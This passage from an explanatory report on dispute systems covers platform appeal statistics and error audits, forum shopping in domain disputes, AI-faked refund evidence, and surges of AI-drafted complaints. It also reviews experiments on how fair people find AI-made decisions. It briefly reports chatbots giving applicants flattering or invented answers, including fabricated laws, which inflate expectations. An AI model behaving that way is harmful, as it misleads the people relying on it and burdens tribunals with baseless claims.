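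Meta's own figure is higher. It reported that outside bodies made 491 decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025, that 295 of them went against it, and that it implemented 32 percent. The 32 percent probably refers only to those 295, since the other 40 percent of decisions agreed with Meta. In that case, Meta would have implemented about 94 decisions. It published these numbers without giving its reasons for rejecting the rest.

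The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because User Rights covers a full year and all of Meta's platforms, but the available evidence points the same way. In March 2025, Appeals Centre Europe said that Meta had begun implementing its decisions (Kroet, 2025, *Facebook tops content removal complaints at Irish dispute body*). A year later, the centre knew of only a handful of cases, out of more than 1,000, in which Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube had carried out its decisions for the three campaign and monitoring groups. There may be other such cases, because the centre does not receive consistent data from platforms.

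Results vary within the same company. Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude in March 2026 after the centre decided that the blurred image followed the rules. TikTok restored a Romanian user's suspended account, but by mid-April 2026 it had not removed a video whose AI-generated voiceover made a real newsreader appear to make false claims about the war in Ukraine.

### eBay granted first appeals without reading them

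eBay's process for unpaid items went to the other extreme, since it automatically granted every first appeal against a strike. Rule writes that buyers did not know this when they filled in a form explaining why the strike was a mistake.

Granting these appeals automatically saved a great deal of work. Staff read only the later appeals. If there were 3,000 of those a year, and they made up 2 percent of all appeals, the total was about 150,000 a year. Reading the other 147,000 at ten minutes each would have taken 24,500 hours, the work of about 14 full-time employees. Forgiving a first strike also carried little risk, because a buyer who habitually failed to pay would soon get another strike.

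But the policy hid which strikes were mistaken. A seller who punished honest buyers would look the same as one whose buyers happened to appeal often. Two buyers with equally good excuses could end up with different records because only one had appealed. A model trained on these reversals would learn to treat every appealed first strike as a mistake.

eBay could have kept the policy and still learned from the forms. If staff had read a random 400 first appeals a year and checked them with the sellers, they could have estimated the share of mistaken strikes among those appeals to within about five percentage points. They would still have known nothing about the strikes that buyers did not appeal.

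### Auditing decisions that nobody appealed

To find the missing part of the error rate, an operator only has to re-check a random sample of unappealed decisions, since reviewers have already looked again at the rest. It then adds the two groups together:

error rate = appeal rate × overturn rate + (1 − appeal rate) × error rate among unappealed decisions

If the two imaginary platforms with identical appeal statistics each audit 2,000 unappealed decisions, the first should find about 28 mistakes, or 1.4 percent. Adding the 0.6 percent that appeals uncovered gives an error rate of 2 percent, plus or minus about half a percentage point. The second should find about 390 mistakes, so the audit easily distinguishes the two platforms. It would need barely more cases if each platform made 100 million decisions instead of 100,000.

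The auditors have to be very accurate when mistakes are rare. If they wrongly reject just 2 percent of the first platform's correct decisions, they will report 39 false mistakes on top of the 28 real ones, and the estimated error rate will more than double. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes one way to address this problem in audits of Facebook and Instagram removals. Two people may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree.

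Meta's sample includes removals whether or not anyone appealed them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also described these mistakes as less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. The second figure is much smaller because it divides the same mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts, most of which raised no question.

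Facebook reversed 35 percent of the removals that EU users appealed and 3.3 percent of all removals there, while the worldwide audit found that up to 10 percent of removals were wrong. If the 3.3 and 10 percent figures applied to the same content, and every restored item had been removed by mistake, appeals would have corrected only about a third of the mistaken removals.

Meta audits itself against its own rules, and the measure covers most but not all of its enforcement actions. The measure also leaves out harmful posts that Facebook failed to remove, which are the subject of most of the cases Appeals Centre Europe reviewed. To find those mistakes, auditors have to sample content that is still online. Meta does this too, but the results depend on how it trains its reviewers. The measured share of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025, and Meta's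 *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and procedures.

Percentages can also miss a sudden failure, so Meta estimates the number of items it wrongly removes, a measure it defines in *False Positive Volume* (2025). Its rate of mistakes was steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled wrongful removals. A quarterly average would have hidden most of that increase, so an operator that relies on automated decisions should also audit small samples every day.

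Outside bodies could use the same method on default decisions. If platforms had to hand over the content for a random 400 of Appeals Centre Europe's 7,378 default cases, its staff could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share they would have overturned. Someone other than the platform has to draw the random sample, or the platform could choose the cases in which its decisions are easiest to defend.

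Meta said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure how much harmful content remains on its platforms, while also deploying more advanced AI to enforce its rules. Measuring with AI would allow much larger samples. But if the model that checks posts misses the same violations as the model that moderates them, the estimate will be too low. To detect this, people would need to label a random part of each sample without seeing either model's answer.

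## How do parties game a dispute system, and what has limited it?

Some wrong decisions happen because a party has learned how to get them. Rule recalls that whenever eBay launched a dispute process, some of its millions of users tested it from every angle for ways to exploit it. The weak point might be a fixed rule, a public rating, the choice of adjudicator or the evidence. Since language models made complaints easy to write, the weak point has increasingly been the adjudicator's time.

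### Sellers who cancelled sales that had gone through

eBay refunded its fee when buyer and seller agreed to cancel a sale. Some sellers therefore completed a sale, kept the buyer's money and told eBay that the sale was off. If the fee was $5, for example, a merchant who did this 10,000 times a year would save $50,000. The software had applied its rule correctly each time, with nothing to go on except the seller's word.

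Rule's team began asking the buyer to confirm the cancellation. The buyer knew what had happened and had no reason to lie for the seller, since a share of a $5 fee was too small to be tempting. If the buyer did not confirm, the seller might have been cheating, but eBay could not be sure because honest buyers also ignore emails. Rule does not report how many false cancellations the check caught. The same check would be weaker if the two parties could recover $200 with a false story, because a share of that would give the buyer a reason to lie.

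### Car buyers who threatened bad reviews

In 2005, high-volume car sellers complained to eBay about feedback extortion. A buyer would admit that the car matched its description but threaten a negative rating unless the seller added something not in the listing. Sellers usually gave in. Even a busy seller sold only about ten cars a month, so one bad rating stayed on the front page of the seller's profile for a long time and could cost more than $1,000 in lost sales. The buyer risked little, because a few cheap purchases soon pushed any bad rating off the buyer's own front page.

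eBay's answer was Independent Feedback Review, in which people with knowledge of car repair decided whether a rating should count. eBay assigned cases in rotation to three outside organisations: the Better Business Bureau, NetNeutrals and SquareTrade. They could discount a rating on any of four written grounds:

- the reviewer had made no good-faith effort to complete the deal;
- the reviewer had waited too long to leave the rating;
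- there was clear and convincing evidence that the comment was factually wrong;
- the reviewer had tried to extract excessive value from the other party.

Rule's team also worried that bad sellers would file repeatedly to clean up their records, so each filing cost $130 and the comment stayed up even if the seller won. A successful filing removed the rating from the seller's score and added a note to the comment that an independent evaluator had found it unwarranted. Buyers could see how often a seller had used the process.

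The process was still running ten years later with few changes. Rule does not report how many sellers filed, how many won or whether the threats became rarer. Each safeguard also had a drawback. The fee was affordable for a seller who stood to lose $1,000 but not for one who sold $50 lamps. An honest seller still had a false accusation on display. Rotation stopped sellers from picking the friendliest organisation, and Rule expected it to keep each one consistent with the other two. But all three could have drifted in the same direction, especially since sellers paid most of the fees that funded the process. Buyers also had nothing to gain by taking part, a problem that Rule raises without describing a solution.

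### Trademark owners who choose the adjudicator

The rotation was meant to fix a flaw in the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which eBay had used as its model. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, adopted the UDRP in 1999. It lets a trademark owner claim a domain name that someone else registered in bad faith, for example to imitate a bank's website. One or three human panelists decide. The complainant chooses which of five approved organisations will run the case, which allows forum shopping, the practice of choosing an adjudicator to improve one's chances. An organisation whose panelists often rule for the domain's owner may therefore lose business.

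The busiest of the five is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. It handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). Complainants also use the other four, which issued about 44 percent of the decisions published in 2025, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* (2026).

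Early results suggest that providers stricter with complainants did badly. By August 2011, complainants had won 86 percent of decisions at WIPO and 88 percent at its main rival, now called Forum (WIPO, 2011). At two providers that had closed, they won only 61 and 65 percent. Those two decided 366 cases between them and may have closed for other reasons, but this is the pattern forum shopping would produce.

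Complainants now have less to gain from choosing one provider over another. In the second quarter of 2025, they won 95 percent of the disputed names at WIPO, 93 percent at Forum and 98 percent at the Czech Arbitration Court, according to GigaLaw's *2025 Q2 Domain Dispute Digest* (2025). The choice could still be harmful, since the rates may be similar because providers have converged on what complainants want.

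*Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the question. It used a language-processing model to extract data from 90,153 English-language decisions and examined how complainants' legal representatives, mostly specialist firms, chose providers. Sixty-two representatives switched provider permanently right after a loss. Another 169 moved back and forth between providers and were more likely to choose one where they had recently won more often. Together, these two groups handled 26,977 disputes, or 34 percent of those in which the complainant had a representative.

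Forum shopping may have affected that many disputes, but it could have changed far fewer. The count includes every dispute the 169 firms handled, even those they would have filed with the same provider anyway. The average correlation between a firm's past success and its choice of provider was also modest, at 0.35, and a firm might win more often at one provider because it sends its easiest cases there. However, the method would miss a firm that chose a lenient provider at the start and stayed with it.

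Adjibi and colleagues suggest that ICANN could assign disputes to providers at random. This would remove the reward for pleasing complainants, but it would also give providers less reason to be fast. An older proposal would let the domain's registrar choose the provider, but the respondent is the registrar's customer, so the bias might then favor respondents.

Random assignment would also have to extend to the individual panelist, because rotating cases between providers would not have changed which panelists each provider gave them to. A study by the attorney Zak Muscovitch, described in Domain Name Wire's *WIPO panelist selection numbers are very different from National Arbitration Forum*, found that a few panelists at Forum heard a disproportionate share of its cases and sided with complainants more often than the typical panelist. Domain Name Wire found the opposite pattern at WIPO.

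### Photographs of damage that never happened

Sellers often refund cheap goods based on a photograph, because shipping an item back and inspecting it can cost more than the item is worth, according to Practical Ecommerce. Image generators make these photographs easy to fake. In Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026), the head of a bedding company describes a customer's photographs of torn sheets. The cotton had not frayed as real cotton does, and one image carried an AI watermark. The company found a handful of similar images in other recent claims.

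A court in China's Hunan province convicted a man of fraud for using fake pictures to claim refunds more than 100 times, according to *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (Xiao 肖, 2026), an article in the newspaper Workers' Daily. He bought durians and other expensive fruit, used AI to make pictures of them rotting, collected refunds and sold the undamaged fruit. The goods were worth just over 16,000 yuan in total, so each claim brought in a little more than $20 on average.

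A seller who spots a fake photograph may still lose the dispute. Li Ran, who sells clothes online, told Xiao that a customer withdrew a refund claim after Li pointed out what was wrong with the photograph. The customer filed again the next day, and the platform paid the refund over Li's objection. A lawyer quoted in the article said platforms often compress images on upload, which can destroy data that might show where the images came from.

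Sellers and hosts can fake evidence too. In 2025 an Airbnb host in New York accused a guest of causing more than £12,000 of damage and sent pictures of a cracked table, according to The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025). Airbnb, which says specialist staff review such claims, told her to pay £5,314 "after careful review of the photos". She appealed, pointing out that the damage looked different in two photographs of the table, and offered a witness. Five days after the newspaper asked about the case, Airbnb told her it had accepted her appeal, and it later refunded her whole booking. It said it could not verify the host's images and gave him a warning. Both photographs were in the file from the start, so a more careful first reviewer could have noticed the difference.

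Buyers can also cheat without a photograph by telling their bank that a parcel never came. The bank may then take the payment back from the seller, which is called a chargeback. Chargebacks protect buyers from dishonest sellers, but they also give a dishonest buyer another chance at a refund if the marketplace has refused one.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how common these frauds are. Many of the estimates come from companies that sell fraud detection, and press reports cover only the fakes that somebody noticed. In April 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission was still asking businesses and the public for evidence about false claims for product recalls, including AI-generated ones, according to Foley's *When Recalls Go Rogue*.

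Xiao quotes a law professor, Wu Shenkuo, who proposes that software handle small, ordinary refund claims and that people review large orders, new accounts and customers who claim often. The reviewers would compare the buyer's pictures with packing videos, product photographs and delivery records. The Hunan man's claims were too small to stand out by value. A limit on frequency might have caught him, unless he had spread the claims over several accounts. It would also catch honest customers who claim often because they buy a lot of fruit.

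Requiring the buyer to return the item is a stronger check, but it is slow, often costs more than the refund, and makes little sense for rotten fruit.

### Complaints written in ten minutes

Claimants can fake evidence to improve their chance of winning a case, but AI also makes it easy to file a weak claim without any fakery. Some of the best figures on this come from Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal where people decide disputes such as unfair dismissal claims. According to Dynamic Business (2026), the commission received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023 and 44,075 in the year to June 2025. It projected 50,000 to 55,000 for the following year.

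In QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026), the Commission's president, Justice Hatcher, describes testing how easy filing had become by typing "I've just been dismissed, what can I do?" into a chatbot. He had an application ready to file within ten minutes and a witness statement a minute later. He considers it "the only reasonable inference" that AI is the main cause of the growth, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*.

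The Commission's own research supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that the research found 40 to 50 percent of applicants in dismissal and related cases used AI to prepare and file their claims. Many of them would have filed anyway. If the same share applied to all the Commission's cases, AI could explain the whole increase only if at least four in five of the applicants who used it would not have filed without it. For AI to explain more than half the increase, that would have to be true of roughly one in two. That is plausible, but the survey does not establish it.

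Other complaint bodies report similar growth:

- The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 percent in a year. It also reported more use of AI by consumers, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system* (2026).
- Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service found that up to a third of a sample of recent complaints appeared to be "generated or heavily assisted" by AI, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. Some took staff a long time to check, which delayed other people's cases.
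- The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264. The office believes this is partly because chatbots suggest it to people looking for help.

In the European case, there were 1,226 more complaints but only 77 more inquiries. The additional complaints may have been weaker or outside the office's remit, or the office may not have had the staff to investigate more of them.

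Some of the growth is welcome. The Financial Ombudsman Service notes that AI can help people who struggle to write or face a language barrier, and that clear, accurate complaints are quicker to resolve. Workers with good cases who would once have given up on the form now get a hearing.

### When a claim is worth filing

A simple model shows why cheaper writing has such a large effect. Let V be the value of winning, p the probability of winning and c the cost of filing, including the claimant's time. Filing pays on average if

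p·V > c, or p > c / V

A claim for a $20 refund that takes $10 worth of time to file is worth filing only if it has more than a 50 percent chance of success. If an AI tool cuts the cost of filing to 5 cents, the threshold falls to 0.25 percent. Someone could then file 10,000 claims with a 1 percent chance each, spend $500 and win about $2,000. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each claim would need more than 800 hours to read them all.

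The Commission's research fits this model. According to Wolters Kluwer (2026), it found that AI had lowered the administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers that used to make some people give up before filing, which means a lower c. It also found that flattering or invented answers from AI could raise applicants' expectations. People decide whether to file based on what they believe p to be, so a chatbot that overstates p adds claims even if c stays the same.

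One remedy is a deposit, D, that claimants lose if they are defeated. Filing then pays if

p·V − (1 − p)·D > c, or p > (c + D) / (V + D)

The table gives the lowest chance of winning at which a $20 claim is worth filing.

| Cost of filing | No deposit | $5 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | 60% |
| $0.05 | 0.25% | 20.2% |

The deposit makes the 10,000 weak claims unprofitable, since 9,900 of them would lose $5 each. But it also deters an honest buyer who values the time needed at $10 and whose chance of winning is only 55 percent, perhaps because nobody can prove who cracked the lamp. People with little money may be unable to risk even $5.

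A deposit does little to deter good forgeries, because p is the chance of winning, whether or not the claim is true. If a fake photograph works 90 percent of the time, the deposit would have to be about $180 to make a $20 claim unprofitable. With a $5 deposit, the platform would need to catch about four fakes in five to have the same effect. Default rules can also raise p. If a party who doesn't respond loses automatically, a baseless claim against someone who never opens the notice may be well worth filing.

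Some claimants can profit without winning. If an employer expects to spend $3,000 defending itself, it may pay $2,000 to end a case it would almost certainly win. The car buyers who threatened bad ratings relied on the same calculation. Ordering the losing claimant to pay the employer's costs makes such claims riskier, and the law firm Ashurst urges employers to seek these orders against people who use AI to pursue hopeless cases. However, the employer has to pay for its defence first, and a worker who has just lost a job may have no money to repay it. The risk of a large bill could also deter people with reasonable claims.

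Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required parties on both sides to say whether and how they used AI in their documents and to check the content, according to Clayton Utz's *Mopping up AI Slop* (2026). A draft form in the Commission's *Exposure draft* (2026) warned that it might dismiss an application or order the applicant to pay costs if the applicant did not comply. Most of the added work in filing comes from checking every legal reference rather than ticking a box. This checking is hardest for people without lawyers, and those who ignore the rule save the most time.

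A British property ombudsman decided not to require consumers to declare their use of AI, although complaints were up more than 50 percent on the previous year, according to The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*. It did not want to create unnecessary barriers to legitimate complaints, and it uses AI itself to manage the volume.

### What repeat players learn

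A repeat player is a party that appears in many disputes and can learn how the system works or shape it. Suppose it costs $200 to find out which evidence persuades the adjudicator, and that knowing this raises the chance of winning a $100 dispute by five percentage points. The knowledge is worth $5 per dispute, so a repeat player recovers the cost after 40 disputes. A buyer with a single dispute over a cracked lamp would not recover it. If a language model decides the disputes, a repeat player could also test which wordings affect its decisions.

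In the domain-name disputes that Adjibi and colleagues studied, fewer than 0.3 percent of complainants filed more than 100 cases each, but they accounted for 23 percent of all cases. The busiest law firm handled 2,631 disputes, almost three times as many as the busiest complainant. The respondent has usually never been in such a dispute and has no say in which provider runs it.

Experience alone does not ensure a win, however. Of the 446 respondents who had been in at least ten disputes, 63 percent lost every one, presumably because many of them really had registered other companies' trademarks. On eBay, sellers who sold many cars were easier to blackmail because they had a reputation to lose. Rule nevertheless concluded that sellers had a systematic advantage over buyers because they had more practice and more resources, and that designers should compensate for this advantage.

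A respondent in a domain-name case can counter this by asking for three panelists instead of one. When the respondent took part, complainants won more than 70 percent of single-panelist cases at nearly every provider but fewer than half of those with three panelists. Most of that gap may come from selection, because people tend to ask for a larger panel when the outcome is uncertain. Adjibi and colleagues found that cases with three panelists took only about a week longer, and they think the evidence supports using three in every case. Requiring three would give inexperienced respondents a say in choosing the panel even if they didn't know they could ask for one, but it would cost more, even in the many cases where nobody responds.

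Penalties for abusive complaints are weak. Panels can rule that a trademark owner used the process in bad faith to try to take someone's domain, and the researchers counted 596 such rulings. But the owner pays no damages, so an occasional reprimand is a minor penalty for a company that files often. Respondents also have little reason to spend time arguing for a ruling that brings them no money.

Operators sometimes try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret. eBay, for example, did not tell buyers that it automatically granted first appeals. Any buyer who knew this could have cleared a first strike by typing a few words. But someone with several accounts could have discovered the policy by experiment, and an honest buyer with a single mistaken strike might have assumed that appealing was pointless.

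## Do people accept decisions made or supported by machines?

A dispute system also depends on how the losers react. If they reject its decisions, they may appeal, go to their bank or stop using the site. Researchers have studied acceptance by asking people how fair a decision seems and by recording what they do afterwards. Most of the evidence on AI adjudicators comes from asking people, and their answers can be a poor guide to their behaviour.

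### Why satisfaction scores can mislead

eBay surveyed its users with the Net Promoter Score, a standard measure of whether customers would recommend a company. Rule, in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, explains why his team lost confidence in the results. Users who won their disputes were satisfied and users who lost were not. The team could therefore raise the score by paying more claims, or by closing cases without finding anyone at fault, but the gains would disappear soon after the payments stopped.

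Suppose 90 percent of buyers who win their disputes and 30 percent of those who lose say they are satisfied. If buyers win 60 percent of disputes, 66 percent of buyers overall are satisfied. If the site starts letting buyers win 80 percent, satisfaction rises to 78 percent, even though the process has not improved and some of the extra refunds may be mistakes. A fairer comparison would look at winners and losers separately.

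People were also bad at predicting their own behaviour. Some said they would close their accounts after a bad experience, but two days later they were using the site more than ever.

### Did buyers come back after a dispute?

Rule's managers wanted to know what dispute resolution was worth in dollars, so his team turned to payment records. They took hundreds of thousands of buyer accounts that were active in one month and separated those that filed a dispute that month from those that did not. For each account they calculated an activity ratio:

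activity ratio = payments in the three months after / payments in the three months before

The team expected winners to spend more and losers to spend less. Instead, they found this:

| Buyers | Average activity ratio |
|---|---|
| Filed no dispute | about 108% |
| Filed a dispute (all outcomes) | about 114% |
| Won a full refund | about 114% |
| Settled amicably with the seller | about 117% |
| Lost | below winners, but above 108% |
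| Waited more than six weeks | below 108% |

Spending fell only among buyers who waited more than six weeks, and they made up less than 1 percent of the accounts. Rule concludes that buyers would rather lose quickly than wait, because their time is worth more to them than a small refund. He thinks amicable settlements did best because a seller putting things right builds more trust than eBay imposing a refund.

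The study does not prove that disputes, or good ways of resolving them, made people spend more. Rule calls it a "backward-looking A/B test", but the definition he cites in a footnote requires random assignment, and nobody assigned the disputes at random. People who are buying more have more chances to end up in a dispute. Suppose 98 of every 100 buyers spend the same before and after, while two are newcomers who spend five times as much afterwards. On average, buyers' later spending is 108 percent of their earlier spending. If the newcomers are 1.8 times as likely to file a dispute because they are buying more, the average among people who file is 114 percent. These invented numbers reproduce Rule's gap even though the disputes changed nobody's behaviour.

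Rule found a much larger gap for accounts filing their first dispute, which fits this explanation because many of those accounts were presumably new. But buyers who took their complaint to their credit card company showed no gain, although they too had been buying and had run into a problem. This fits the explanation less well and suggests that eBay's process did have some effect, unless the people who went to their card company already trusted eBay less.

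The comparisons between outcomes have similar flaws. A case that lasts over six weeks may involve a more serious problem or a more stubborn seller, and either could drive a buyer away.

Some executives joked that eBay should give every new buyer a dispute. The study lacked a randomized experiment, and giving disputes to a random half of new buyers would have provided one. A less harmful experiment could speed up a random selection of real disputes and compare those buyers' later spending with everyone else's.

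Spending is also only a rough measure of acceptance. A buyer who thinks eBay got a case wrong may return for its lower prices. The figures leave out sellers, and they are weak evidence of attitudes to machines because people settled or decided many of the disputes. Rule had a commercial interest in the result too, because he was running Modria when he published the study in 2012.

### What makes a process seem fair

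Psychologists use the term procedural justice for the fairness of how someone makes a decision, as distinct from the decision itself. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews research finding that people are more likely to accept a ruling against them if they think the process was fair.

Being heard is a large part of why people accept a decision. They value the chance to speak because it might change the result, but they may also value it when it has little influence, because it acknowledges them as members of the community with their own views. The chance to speak has this effect only if they believe someone has listened.

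People also want a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment and reasons for the decision. Losers ask for reasons more often than winners do, and they accept specific explanations more readily than vague ones. Reasons can reassure them that the decision-maker considered their arguments without bias.

Procedural fairness in law overlaps with this but does not depend on how people feel. It usually includes the right to be heard, an impartial judge and timely notice (*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, 2025). A trial before a polite judge with a hidden interest in the case would be unfair even if both parties felt well treated.

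### Robot court: the case John Smith always loses

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested how people would judge a machine in the same role. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who seeks a refund, bail or a lighter sentence, depending on the version. In the refund version, he believes the lens of his $2,500 camera is smudged, and the dispute goes to arbitration. He loses in every version, so the outcome cannot explain differences in the ratings.

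The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided the case, whether John had a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow the reasoning. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The regression results imply these averages:

| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
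| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Sentencing | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Overall, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower. The differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that people mind an algorithm less when it decides about a camera than about a prison sentence. In an earlier American experiment, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), the task did matter. People rated humans and algorithms similarly for scheduling work, but thought algorithms less fair for hiring and evaluating staff.

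Participants' ratings depended more on the kind of case John faced than on the kind of judge. Even with a human arbitrator, they rated the refund procedure lower than an algorithm that sentenced him for manslaughter. They may have sympathised with a customer who had sent photographs and been refused, or disliked the retailer's requirement that disputes go to arbitration.

A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and 5,086 people. Participants rated the algorithm 0.58 points less fair than the human. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.30, with no clear difference between humans and algorithms. An algorithm that offers both should therefore seem about as fair as a human who offers neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". A human who also offers both would again seem fairer, but that may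 cost too much in a dispute over a $50 lamp. In such a case, the realistic alternative to a program that gives the buyer a hearing may be an employee who skims the file.

The researchers also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate belief, to study why the algorithm scored lower. Doubts about accuracy accounted for about 29 percent of the gap, doubts about thoroughness for 27 percent, doubts about whether the judge understood John for 12 percent, and doubts about whether John could voice his arguments for 2 percent. If this is right, evidence that a system is accurate could improve its reputation more than a friendlier manner would. But the researchers did not randomly vary these beliefs, so the percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check from the data.

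These experiments also took place before chatbots were widely used. In the refund story, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for an algorithm. People who now talk to language models every day may react differently.

### A human reviewer closes the gap, even a careless one

Two newer experiments, reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), covered sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants in total. Participants evaluated a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. The researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief, according to NJB's announcement of a seminar on the work, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

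Adding human review eliminated the average fairness gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, so some groups may remain unconvinced even when the average gap disappears.

A smaller experiment reached a similar result. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both. Participants rated the AI's decision as less fair in its procedure and in how it treated people, but rated the joint decision much like the human one. The similar ratings for joint and human decisions would be weak evidence on their own. If there were three equal groups of 88, and ratings varied as much as in the robot-court experiments, a study of this size would miss a half-point gap on a seven-point scale more than half the time. The larger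 experiments make the finding more credible.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Suppose a company has one employee approve 400 AI decisions an hour, or one every nine seconds. If the public considers this as fair as a careful review, hiring more reviewers would not improve the company's reputation. The company therefore cannot use fairness ratings to decide how many reviewers it needs. It would have to test whether they catch mistakes, for example by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to their work.

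### Explanations raise trust and discourage appeals

In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced an experiment with 859 British adults, described in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Participants imagined losing a court case decided with help from AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

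With an explanation, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

These are large changes, but the announcement's headline goes too far in saying that people "trust" such decisions. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4, people given an explanation were about neutral on reliability, still below neutral on emotional trust, and still leaning towards an appeal. All three groups imagined an AI-assisted decision, so the figures also do not show whether explanations made people trust it as much as a decision by a judge alone.

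The Dublin researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. In the robot-court experiments, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness mattered most in explaining why people prefer human judges. Both findings can hold, because an explanation could make people feel respected without removing their doubts about a machine's accuracy.

Whether fewer appeals are an improvement depends on who stops appealing. On the imaginary platform described earlier, appeals correct 600 of 2,000 wrong decisions. Suppose a soothing explanation persuades a third of the people who would have appealed to accept the decision instead, whether or not they have a good case. The appeal rate falls from 1.09 to 0.73 percent and the overturn rate stays at 55 percent, so the published figures look the same or better. But appeals now correct only 400 wrong decisions,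 which leaves 200 more people with a wrong decision.

People may also accept a decision against them more readily when they learn what others have been through. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and a display showed them alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display increased trust and perceived legitimacy, even though every participant saw decisions that went against their preferences. This result may not carry over well to a dispute between two people. A voter can accept an unwelcome policy as part of living with others, but a buyer who reads the seller's story may still think the seller is lying.

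None of these participants lost a real case. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a methodological review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that many defined trust incompletely or not at all. The definitions often left out vulnerability, meaning that a person must have something to lose in order to trust someone. Someone who reads about John Smith's camera has nothing to lose, so a rating of the story measures an opinion about fairness more than a willingness to depend on the machine.

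### Do people trust AI more once they have used it?

The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) describes a September survey, conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi, in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI reported trusting it significantly more than those who did not. Both organisations have an interest in this result because the association offers an AI arbitrator and Jus Mundi supplies AI tools for arbitration, including in a partnership with the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre discussed by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

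The title implies that experience creates trust, but trusting AI can also lead people to use it. Suppose 100 arbitrators have fixed opinions of AI, and the 13 with the highest opinions decide to use it. The users will trust AI more than the others even though using it has changed nobody's mind. People who try AI and dislike it also tend to stop, so they are no longer counted among regular users. To show that experience builds trust, researchers would have to survey the same people over time or, better, give the tools to a random selection of arbitrators.

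Regular users of AI may be a small minority. In a survey reported in Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, only 13 percent of arbitrators used AI tools. In a 2025 survey of 2,402 people by White & Case and Queen Mary University of London, 64 percent said they had used AI for factual and legal research in the previous five years, according to Asia Business Daily's *91% of Arbitration Practitioners Plan to Use AI*. That survey also included company lawyers, academics and people who finance claims. How many people count as AI users, and who they are, depends heavily on whom a survey asks and what it counts as use.

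Arbitrators and lawyers also do not have their own money at stake. An arbitrator who finds that AI summarises long briefs well has good reason to trust it for that task, but a builder who loses a payment dispute needs to know whether the decision was right.

### High trust and deserved trust

Trust in a system should match how well the system works. A token human reviewer can make trust too high, since the reviewer raises perceived fairness without necessarily correcting anything. Trust can also be too low. Taobao's sellers, for example, complained of a jury bias that changed few outcomes in simulations.

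Supporters of AI arbitration reasonably object to a double standard. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, observes in the association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration’s Future* that people readily accept opaque human decisions despite decades of research on their flaws. Human judges can give reasons that are not their real ones, and nobody can rerun a judge's decision with one fact changed. But courts also disqualify judges with conflicts of interest and allow appeals. People who trust a judge they cannot fully understand may be relying on those safeguards, which a new AI system does not automatically have.

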